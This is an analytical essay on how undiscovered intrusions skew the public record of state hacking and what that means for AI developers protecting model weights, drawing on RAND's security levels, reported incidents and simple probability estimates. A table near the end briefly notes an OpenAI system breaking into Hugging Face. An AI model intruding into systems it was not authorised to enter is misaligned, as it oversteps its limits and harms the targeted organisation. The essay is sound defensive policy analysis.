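FireEye had no commercial reason to invent the decline in Chinese hacking. It cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*, and MIT Technology Review reported that it laid off about 10 percent of its staff. This is good evidence that FireEye believed hacking had fallen, but weaker evidence that it had. Companies don't hire anyone to remove intruders they haven't noticed, so FireEye's sales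 would also have suffered if the hackers had become harder to detect.

Xi was also centralising the military's hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private profit. Some of the thefts may have been side jobs for Chinese companies. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it was trying to modernise its army and reduce corruption. If so, hacking would probably recover once the new organisation was working.

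There is evidence of a recovery. An Australian Strategic Policy Institute study, described by Segal in 2018, found that China was clearly or probably breaking its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. Later that year, the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese theft by hacking had become more frequent and sophisticated since March. The report relied partly on a survey in which 68 percent of incident professionals named China as a source of attacks, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The survey didn't measure what share of attacks came from China, and the agency was making a case against China in a trade dispute. A recovery could also mean that China had shown restraint until relations worsened, so it doesn't show that the reorganisation was the cause.

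The public record is least able to test the explanation that the hackers became stealthier. Before 2014, some Chinese groups were careless enough to check Facebook from the equipment they used for hacking. Firms had exposed their methods in detail, and FireEye describes one group that replaced its best-known tools after a report in late 2014, in some cases with tools built to avoid detection. FireEye saw no coordinated change of tactics across the groups, but it could judge only the groups it could still see. The Brickstorm intrusions show that China-linked hackers can now stay hidden for more than a year, but not when this became common.

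Finally, the hackers may have chosen other targets. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Kaspersky's finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye followed one group that seems to have stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 and went on to hack organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye acknowledged that what it could see depended on where it had customers, so it could have mistaken a move to Russia for a fall in hacking.

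These explanations can all be partly true. If the hackers carried out half as many intrusions, directed half of those at places FireEye couldn't see, and were half as likely to be noticed in the rest, the count would drop from 70 to about 9. The intelligence agencies' agreement with FireEye makes some real decline likely, but its size is unknown. Oppenheimer's doubts about attempts to measure states' restraint apply fully here.

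The count also doesn't measure compliance. The agreement banned theft for commercial advantage, but FireEye counted every successful break-in. It noted that stolen navigation technology, for example, could serve an army or a company. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, found fairly limited evidence of blatant violations. It suggests that the word "knowingly" in the agreement may have encouraged China to make its role easier to deny. Its finding is compatible with the Australian study's conclusion that China was at least probably in breach, because the two use different standards of proof.

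### Tests with a known number of attempts

Red teams know how often they tried to break in and how often they succeeded, and they can measure what share of their break-ins the organisation notices. Suppose Company B hires a red team that breaks in 20 times, and B notices four of the break-ins. If B is equally good at noticing real intruders, the four real intrusions it discovered imply a total of about 20. This estimate is imprecise because, with only 20 tests, the true discovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent, which would put the total between 9 and 70.

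Published results often omit the number of attempts, even when the testers know it. CISA's fiscal 2022 figure of 54 percent for valid accounts is a share of successful attempts, according to MeriTalk, not a success rate. The same is true of the 41 percent that The Record gives for fiscal 2023. If testers got in 54 times in 540 attempts with valid accounts, and 46 times in 92 attempts with all other methods, valid accounts would make up 54 percent of the successes but work only a fifth as often per attempt. The drop to 41 percent could therefore mean that companies protected their accounts better or that testers had more success with other methods.

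Other CISA figures come closer to real success rates. Emails with deceptive links worked 33 percent of the time in fiscal 2022, The Record reported. Defences at the network edge blocked 13 percent of such attempts, and those on the device blocked 78 percent of links or attachments. These figures can't all describe the same attempts, because if 87 percent passed the first barrier and 22 percent of those passed the second, only 19 percent would get through, not 33. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) gives each technique's success rate across 145 assessments (143 according to the announcement by CISA (2024)), but a rate per assessment doesn't show how many tries each success took.

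The greater weakness is that red teams don't behave like a patient state. They work to a deadline and within the law, so they can't bribe an employee, break into a supplier or wait a year for a new software flaw. A defence that stops them may only delay a foreign intelligence service. Hurried testers are also probably easier to notice, in which case B discovers an even smaller share of real spies than the test suggests. The organisations that receive these assessments aren't a random sample, and those CISA assesses are mainly in critical infrastructure.

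### Comparing companies with and without a defence

Insurers know which customers made a claim after a real attack. They often also know which defences each customer had, which lets them calculate the share of customers with a given defence who made a claim. Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024). One of the studies, by the insurance broker Marsh, compared customers' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. The last column of the table converts Marsh's ratios into percentages.

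| Defence | How many times less likely a claim was | Equivalent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down features that attackers could use) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of laptops and servers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Staff training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| MFA | 1.44 | 31% |

MFA came last among the 11 defences that Marsh tested, yet a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99 percent. Both results could be right, because a company can be breached through a single account that it left without MFA, and MFA does little to stop an intruder who exploits a software flaw. Marsh's customers may also face more capable attackers. In a study of Google accounts, one form of MFA stopped 94 percent of attacks that began with phishing but only 76 percent of targeted ones.

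The ratios don't prove that the defences caused the reductions, because companies that adopt one defence tend to be more careful in general. Suppose that half of companies are careful and half are careless, and that 2 percent of the careful ones and 8 percent of the careless ones make a claim each year. If 80 percent of the careful companies and 20 percent of the careless ones own a product that has no effect, 3.2 percent of owners and 6.8 percent of non-owners will make a claim. The useless product appears to cut claims by more than half, about as much as monitoring does in Marsh's results. Woods and Seymour found a possible sign of this in another study. Among ransomware victims, 69 percent of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it, although MFA doesn't help victims restore files.

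Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to get around this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using an official survey of Israeli companies. In the raw data, companies with more precautions had more incidents, partly because many companies buy defences after an attack. The researchers therefore compared 384 companies that had fully implemented a government security directive from June 2017 with 609 that knew of it but hadn't. The directive predated the incidents in the survey, which occurred in 2019 or later.

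| | Fully implemented | Partly or not implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of precautions, out of 20 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Companies with an incident in the past year | 42% | 49% |

Dividing the 7-point difference in incidents by the 1.1 additional precautions gives a reduction of about 6 points per precaution. The full analysis, which also accounts for size, industry and other characteristics, produces a similar estimate. For the companies most at risk, adopting six basic precautions, such as prompt updates and MFA, lowered the chance of an incident from 80 percent to 42 percent.

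This holds only if implementing the directive affected incidents through the precautions alone. Gandal and his colleagues take implementation as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant managers may do other useful things that the survey didn't cover. They probably also notice more attacks, which would hide some of the benefit. The survey counted any attack that a company had to handle, including failed ones, and only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported harm.

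Surveys, like insurance claims, also miss thefts that nobody discovers, so a company with poor monitoring may look safe in both. The most dependable finding in Woods and Seymour's review is that companies that expose fewer systems and install updates quickly tend to have fewer incidents. Several studies agree, and the finding makes technical sense. It is also unlikely to be marketing, because neither measure requires a company to buy a particular product. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to spies who use secret flaws.

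### Reports of attacks that failed

American aviation has a system for learning from near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report them in confidence to NASA, which isn't their regulator, and reporting gives them some protection from penalties. An equivalent for hacking would collect reports of failed attacks, including how far the intruders got and which defence stopped them. Ali and Hicks cite researchers who argue that such a system needs the same confidentiality, impunity and independence.

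British regulators already receive some reports that the law doesn't require. Besides the 103 reports for 2024 described earlier, Ali and Hicks learned of 59 that fell outside the NIS rules. Of these, 48 came from health care in England and five came from water companies, all five about cybersecurity. Some organisations are evidently willing to report lesser incidents, but the regulators released almost no detail useful for comparing defences.

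Near-miss reports would still be a biased sample. Suppose hackers make 100 attempts on a group of companies and succeed in 10. If the companies report 8 of the successes but only 30 of the 90 failures, the attacks will seem to succeed 21 percent of the time instead of 10. Companies would be especially unlikely to report attempts that software blocked automatically, so the most effective defences could get the least credit. An intruder who fails at the first barrier also leaves few clues about whether he worked for a state. And because companies repel some attempts without noticing, nobody can count them all the way aviation authorities count flights that took off safely.

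## What does the bias change for AI developers' security plans?

An AI developer's most valuable possession is often a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. There is no confirmed public case of a government stealing the weights of a leading model, so developers planning against such a theft have to rely on evidence from intrusions into other kinds of company and on expert judgement.

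*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the best-known attempt to combine the two. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, sorts attackers into five categories by their resources, and describes five matching levels of security.

| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
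| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

SL4 is meant to stop hackers who can run more than 100 operations a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that a leading state prioritizes. In 2024, RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

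### Which parts rest on public cases?

RAND lists most of the 38 methods because somebody has publicly documented their use against a real system. It includes several methods specific to AI because most of the experts who commented on them thought they were new but likely to work. It includes a few advanced methods because more than one expert testified that attackers had used them, although no public evidence was available.

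RAND also asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each category of attacker would be to succeed with each method in a single operation. It interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 worked at leading AI companies and six for governments on national security. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, and they don't measure how often attackers use a method. A method with a 20 percent chance of success per operation has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A method that nearly always works may be rarely used because attackers have easier ones.

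Public cases could only raise these scores. RAND disregarded an expert's opinion that a method was beyond a category of attacker if such attackers were publicly known to have used it. When there were no public cases, RAND did not overrule an expert who thought a method was feasible. This makes sense because undiscovered attacks leave no public cases, but it means the public record can be used to correct experts who underestimate attackers and not those who overestimate them.

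Small differences in the scores can add expensive security requirements. RAND generally assigned a security measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method the measure guards against. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories of attacker and higher for state hackers, so a company that needs SL4 has to defend against methods that a company at SL3 can ignore. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND combined their numbers, ranges and verbal comments into a rough consensus rather than calculating averages.

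The experts agreed most about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, which are also the best documented. They disagreed more about physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, recruited employees and the abilities of leading states. They may have agreed on the familiar attacks partly because they had read the same threat reports. If so, their judgments share the biases of those reports.

RAND warns that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their testimony is valuable, but it comes from a small group, outsiders can't check it, and it covers only attacks that somebody discovered.

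RAND's supporting claim that most advanced hacking groups persist for years before discovery is weaker, because the study it cites measured how long secret software flaws last, not how long intruders stay. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage leaves out undiscovered intruders, so it can't refute the claim, and nobody has good evidence either way.

RAND has since extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which again relies mainly on consulting experts, lists 44 ways of obtaining them. The participants rated recruiting employees and exploiting other human weaknesses as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs. An employee who explains a technique over dinner leaves no log entry, and the published rankings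 of initial access vectors have no category for such disclosures, so a developer that set its priorities from those rankings alone would spend nothing on this risk.

### What the December 2026 rating measures

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the leading AI labs were at or just below SL3, according to a Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post. The *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Mehta's fuller account, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. She said the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to stop a country like China.

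The rating describes how well the companies protect their weights and isn't evidence that anybody has stolen them. Weak protection does make a successful theft more likely, and it may also make a theft harder to notice, since SL3 includes regular searches for intruders and automatic detection of unusual activity. A company that lacks some of these measures has less reason to be reassured when it finds no sign of a theft.

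Mehta also calls SL3 "required", which goes further than RAND does. RAND's levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, not which attackers a company ought to stop. Still, the companies don't seem to dispute the main point. In a risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

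### Intrusions on record at AI developers

The best-known intrusion at an AI developer became public through a leak to the press. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reported that executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 but didn't disclose it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

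The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a government, and they didn't tell the FBI. They may well have been right about the hacker, but no outside investigator had a chance to check. A researcher must therefore leave the case out of a count of state intrusions, though the evidence for doing so is the executives' belief, passed on by two anonymous people. A list limited to stolen weights would also omit the case, because what the hacker took was closer to algorithmic insights than to weights.

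A 2026 attack, which Google attributed to a North Korean group, had a clearer link to a state. The hackers took over the account of a programmer who maintained Axios, a popular free software package, and published two versions containing a backdoor. OpenAI's process for signing its Mac applications automatically downloaded and ran one of them, according to The Hacker News (2026). That process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to prove that programs such as ChatGPT Desktop are genuine, and the company revoked the certificate.

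If Google is right, hackers working for a state ran their code inside OpenAI's systems. That meets the definition of a state intrusion, but it is weak evidence about theft of weights. The hackers poisoned a package used by many companies and may not have been targeting OpenAI. The case was also unusually easy to discover, because anyone could download and examine the package. Hackers who wrote a separate tool for a single developer would leave no such public evidence.

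After an attack through the TanStack packages, OpenAI wrote that the earlier Axios attack had led it to speed up some security controls, including a setting that makes its systems wait before installing newly released package versions. This was a sensible response to a kind of attack that did recur. But developers can't respond this way to thefts they never learn about, so a developer that learns only from known incidents will keep improving its defences against conspicuous attacks.

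Google and Microsoft develop AI models too, so counting Operation Aurora and the theft of Microsoft's signing key would make the list longer. Several other events belong on separate lists:

| Event | Why it isn't a recorded state intrusion at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Suspected Chinese hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and as former US officials in emails to AI policy experts | The targets worked at places such as think tanks and universities, and the reports concern attempts |
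| People applied to Anthropic under false identities | The company reported being targeted, not that an impostor had gained access |
| Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room | The accused was an employee, and the accounts cited here show no link to a state |
| A rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model | The rival can do this through ordinary accounts, without entering the company's systems |
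| An OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face | No government was behind it |

The security firm Proofpoint found that the impersonators had approached fewer than ten people (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). It concluded that the hackers wanted to learn about American policy rather than steal technology. It would be a mistake to count the campaign as an attack on Anthropic just because the hackers used its name.

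The recorder shows how physical evidence affects what becomes public. OpenAI found it around September 30, 2026 (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*), and the engineer's arrest was public within two weeks (SecurityWeek, *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). An employee who simply remembered what colleagues said in the same room would have left no physical evidence.

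RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites models from Meta and Mistral. These leaks were publicly known because copies were available online, whereas a spy would keep stolen weights private.

### Who would have to report stolen weights?

New laws on AI require developers to report certain incidents, but a theft may fall outside them, and the reports go to officials.

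| Rule | Does stealing weights trigger a report? | Usual deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The legislature's 2025 bill covered thefts that showed an increased risk of critical harm; later amendments brought the law closer to California's | 72 hours | State officials |
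| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the developer becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

California's condition excludes the most likely form of espionage, because a foreign agency that copied a model and used it for its own research would probably not injure anyone in a way that investigators could trace to the theft. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. The European code covers theft without injury, but signing it is voluntary, and European law requires officials to protect confidential information in the reports they receive.

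Stock market rules may add more to the public record. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and must now disclose material incidents to investors. A theft of weights is more likely to be material for a company whose main product is its models than for one as large and diversified as Microsoft. The duty to disclose could shrink if the SEC relaxes its rules.

### How much does silence prove?

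Suppose that, before considering the public record, somebody thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has stolen a particular developer's weights in the past few years. Suppose also that such a theft would have had a 30 percent chance of becoming public by now, perhaps because there was a 50 percent chance of discovery and a 60 percent chance of disclosure after that. If $p$ is the prior probability and $r$ the chance of publicity, and nobody reports a theft that didn't happen, then

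$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.06} \approx 0.15$$

The lack of a report therefore lowers the probability only from 20 to about 15 percent. Both inputs are guesses, and the answer depends on them.

| Prior probability of theft | 10% chance of publicity | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
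| 50% | 47% | 41% | 29% | 9% |

A lack of reports is strong evidence only in the right-hand column, which might fit ransomware or a leak onto the internet. For quiet theft by a state, the prior matters much more. Someone who starts at 5 percent and someone who starts at 50 percent will still disagree widely after years without a report.

The lack of a public report is stronger evidence against a possible theft the longer ago it would have happened. If a developer initially puts the chance of a theft at 20 percent, and a theft has a 30 percent chance of becoming public each year, three years without a report lower the estimate to 8 percent. But if half of all such thefts never become public, the estimate stays above 11 percent however long the developer waits.

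The same calculation applies across the industry. If five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of having had their weights stolen, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one theft has occurred. If no theft from any of the five has been publicly reported, the chance falls only to 55 percent. With these inputs, at least one developer has probably lost its weights, even though any given developer probably has not.

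None of this shows that a theft has happened. The 20 percent was an assumption, and the lack of public reports is still slight evidence against theft. The lack of past reports is also a poor guide to future risk, because the models have become more attractive targets. Mehta notes that, according to US officials, both Anthropic and OpenAI have developed software that can break certain encryption standards.

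### Which way each bias pushes the plan

The bias can change which attacks a developer should defend against first. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two equally priced measures. Faster software updates would stop half of the intrusions that exploit software flaws, and hardware security keys would stop 80 percent of those that use stolen credentials. If intrusions follow Mandiant's shares for 2024, updates would prevent 16.5 of every 100 intrusions and keys 12.8, so updates look better. But keys are the better choice if intrusions through software flaws are more than 1.3 times as likely to be recorded as those through stolen credentials.

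A ratio of three or four is plausible, but so is one below 1, since exploited network devices may keep few logs. The choice therefore depends on a ratio nobody has measured. The developer should buy both measures if it can, and otherwise test which route works against its own systems. RAND includes software updates and stronger logins at its two lowest levels, so a developer following its scale doesn't have to choose.

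For log retention, the main biases all lead to underestimating how long intrusions last. Expired logs make long intrusions look shorter, and the longest ones may not have been discovered yet. Suppose the average espionage intrusion lasts 393 days, as in the Brickstorm cases, or about twice as long, 800 days, once the missing cases are included. If the chance of discovery is constant over time, a third year of logs raises the share of intrusions whose start is covered by 9 percentage points if the average is 393 days and by 15 if it is 800. Correcting for the bias makes the extra year more worthwhile, so a developer that would pay for it based on the published figures can do so without knowing how large the bias is.

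Detection targets are different, because published dwell times leave out thieves who finish quickly and leave. A developer that aimed to match Mandiant's overall median of 14 days might discover the intruder long after the weights were gone. Here arithmetic about the developer's own network is more useful than the public record. RAND expected the weights of leading models to take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes the following time at different connection speeds:

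| Speed at which data can leave | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

A developer that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding its weights has more time to notice a theft, however the intruder got in. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits of this kind at SL4. Some of its experts thought the limits were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously hinder that work. The times in the table apply only if the thief needs a complete copy and has only one way to get it out. The limits don't protect algorithmic insights, some of which can be passed on in a short conversation.

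Undiscovered intrusions most obviously affect how much a developer should spend on security, since a developer that counts only known cases will underestimate its risk. The public record can also misdirect that spending. Security firms like to publicise dramatic attacks, which may lead a developer to buy defences against rare techniques before it has removed stray copies of its weights.

A developer can test whether its uncertainty about the risk of theft affects a decision by calculating the probability at which a security measure would pay for itself. In a hypothetical example, a theft would cost the company $10 billion, and the company believes the annual probability is between 1 and 20 percent.

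| Annual cost of the measure | Reduction in the risk of theft | Pays for itself if the annual risk is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | One quarter | 0.2% | Buy |
| $50 million | One quarter | 2% | Depends on the estimate |
| $2 billion | One half | 40% | Don't buy |

The company needs a better estimate of the risk only to decide on the $50 million measure. It can decide on the other two even though its estimates differ by a factor of 20.

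The result depends at least as much on the size of the loss. If a theft also harmed other people and the total loss were $100 billion, the $2 billion measure would pay for itself at a risk of 4 percent. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore reject a measure that society would want it to buy. This is a better argument for regulation than the number of undiscovered intrusions. Anne Neuberger, one of the experts RAND consulted, told the *Financial Times* that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

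### Can unseen attackers justify any expense?

A sceptic can object that no evidence could count against this way of thinking. Security staff cite a discovered state intrusion as proof of the threat, but if investigators find nothing, the staff say that the attackers were too good to be noticed. The experts who know of secret cases can't describe them. Many of those who warn about unseen attackers sell security products, run security teams or work for agencies that want larger budgets. RAND tells readers to assume that capable attackers have methods unknown to security experts, and no company could show that it had dealt with those.

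According to Rosen, better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and limiting employees' access, which could slow the development of models. Measures at the top two levels for algorithmic insights include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Developers are already spending on security against spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes former intelligence officers who watch Anthropic's staff, screened-off areas at OpenAI, and a Meta building that senior vice-presidents need approval to enter. An argument that nobody can refute could justify spending ten times as much on such measures.

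The objection is right about any argument that relies only on what attackers might be able to do. Such an argument doesn't even support spending. Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought SL3 might be enough against every attacker. If the first group is right, money spent on stopping those operations is wasted. A case for an expensive measure has to assume attackers who can get past cheaper defences but not this one, and people can examine that claim because it is about particular abilities.

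Stating a range also lets others challenge the argument. Someone who puts the annual risk of theft between 1 and 20 percent has ruled out 60 percent, along with any measures that would be worthwhile only at that level. They should also say in advance what would change their estimate. For example, a developer could agree to lower its estimate if a thorough search of its systems finds no intruder and its staff notice most of the attacks by a hired red team.

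A developer can learn much more from such a search than from a lack of public reports. If the search would reveal a past theft 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of theft from 20 percent to under 5, whereas a lack of public reports lowers it only to 15. The developer would need to test the 80 percent figure, for example with red teams, though they are probably easier to notice than patient spies. If the true figure were 50 percent, finding nothing would lower the probability to 11 percent. A developer's own staff can therefore form a fairly well-founded view of whether somebody has stolen its weights, which outsiders can't do from the public record alone.

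Governments could help by showing developers some of the secret evidence. Rosen argues that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments. These would let their security teams check whether warnings about advanced attacks match actual cases, although the public would still have to trust the answer without seeing the evidence.

Several defences are worth having almost regardless of how the record is biased, because they work after an intruder has got in. A developer can keep its weights in a few closely monitored places and let employees use them only through software that can't export them. Together, these measures make theft harder for hackers who exploit a secret software flaw, hackers who use a stolen password and dishonest employees. RAND recommends the first measure from SL2 and the second from SL3. Some of its experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should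 have access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

More drastic measures can take years to put in place, so a developer that waits for proof may start too late. If a company might eventually need the top levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise it to plan now for whatever takes longest, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. Making those plans costs far less than carrying them out, and a developer can abandon them if its own tests give it reason to.
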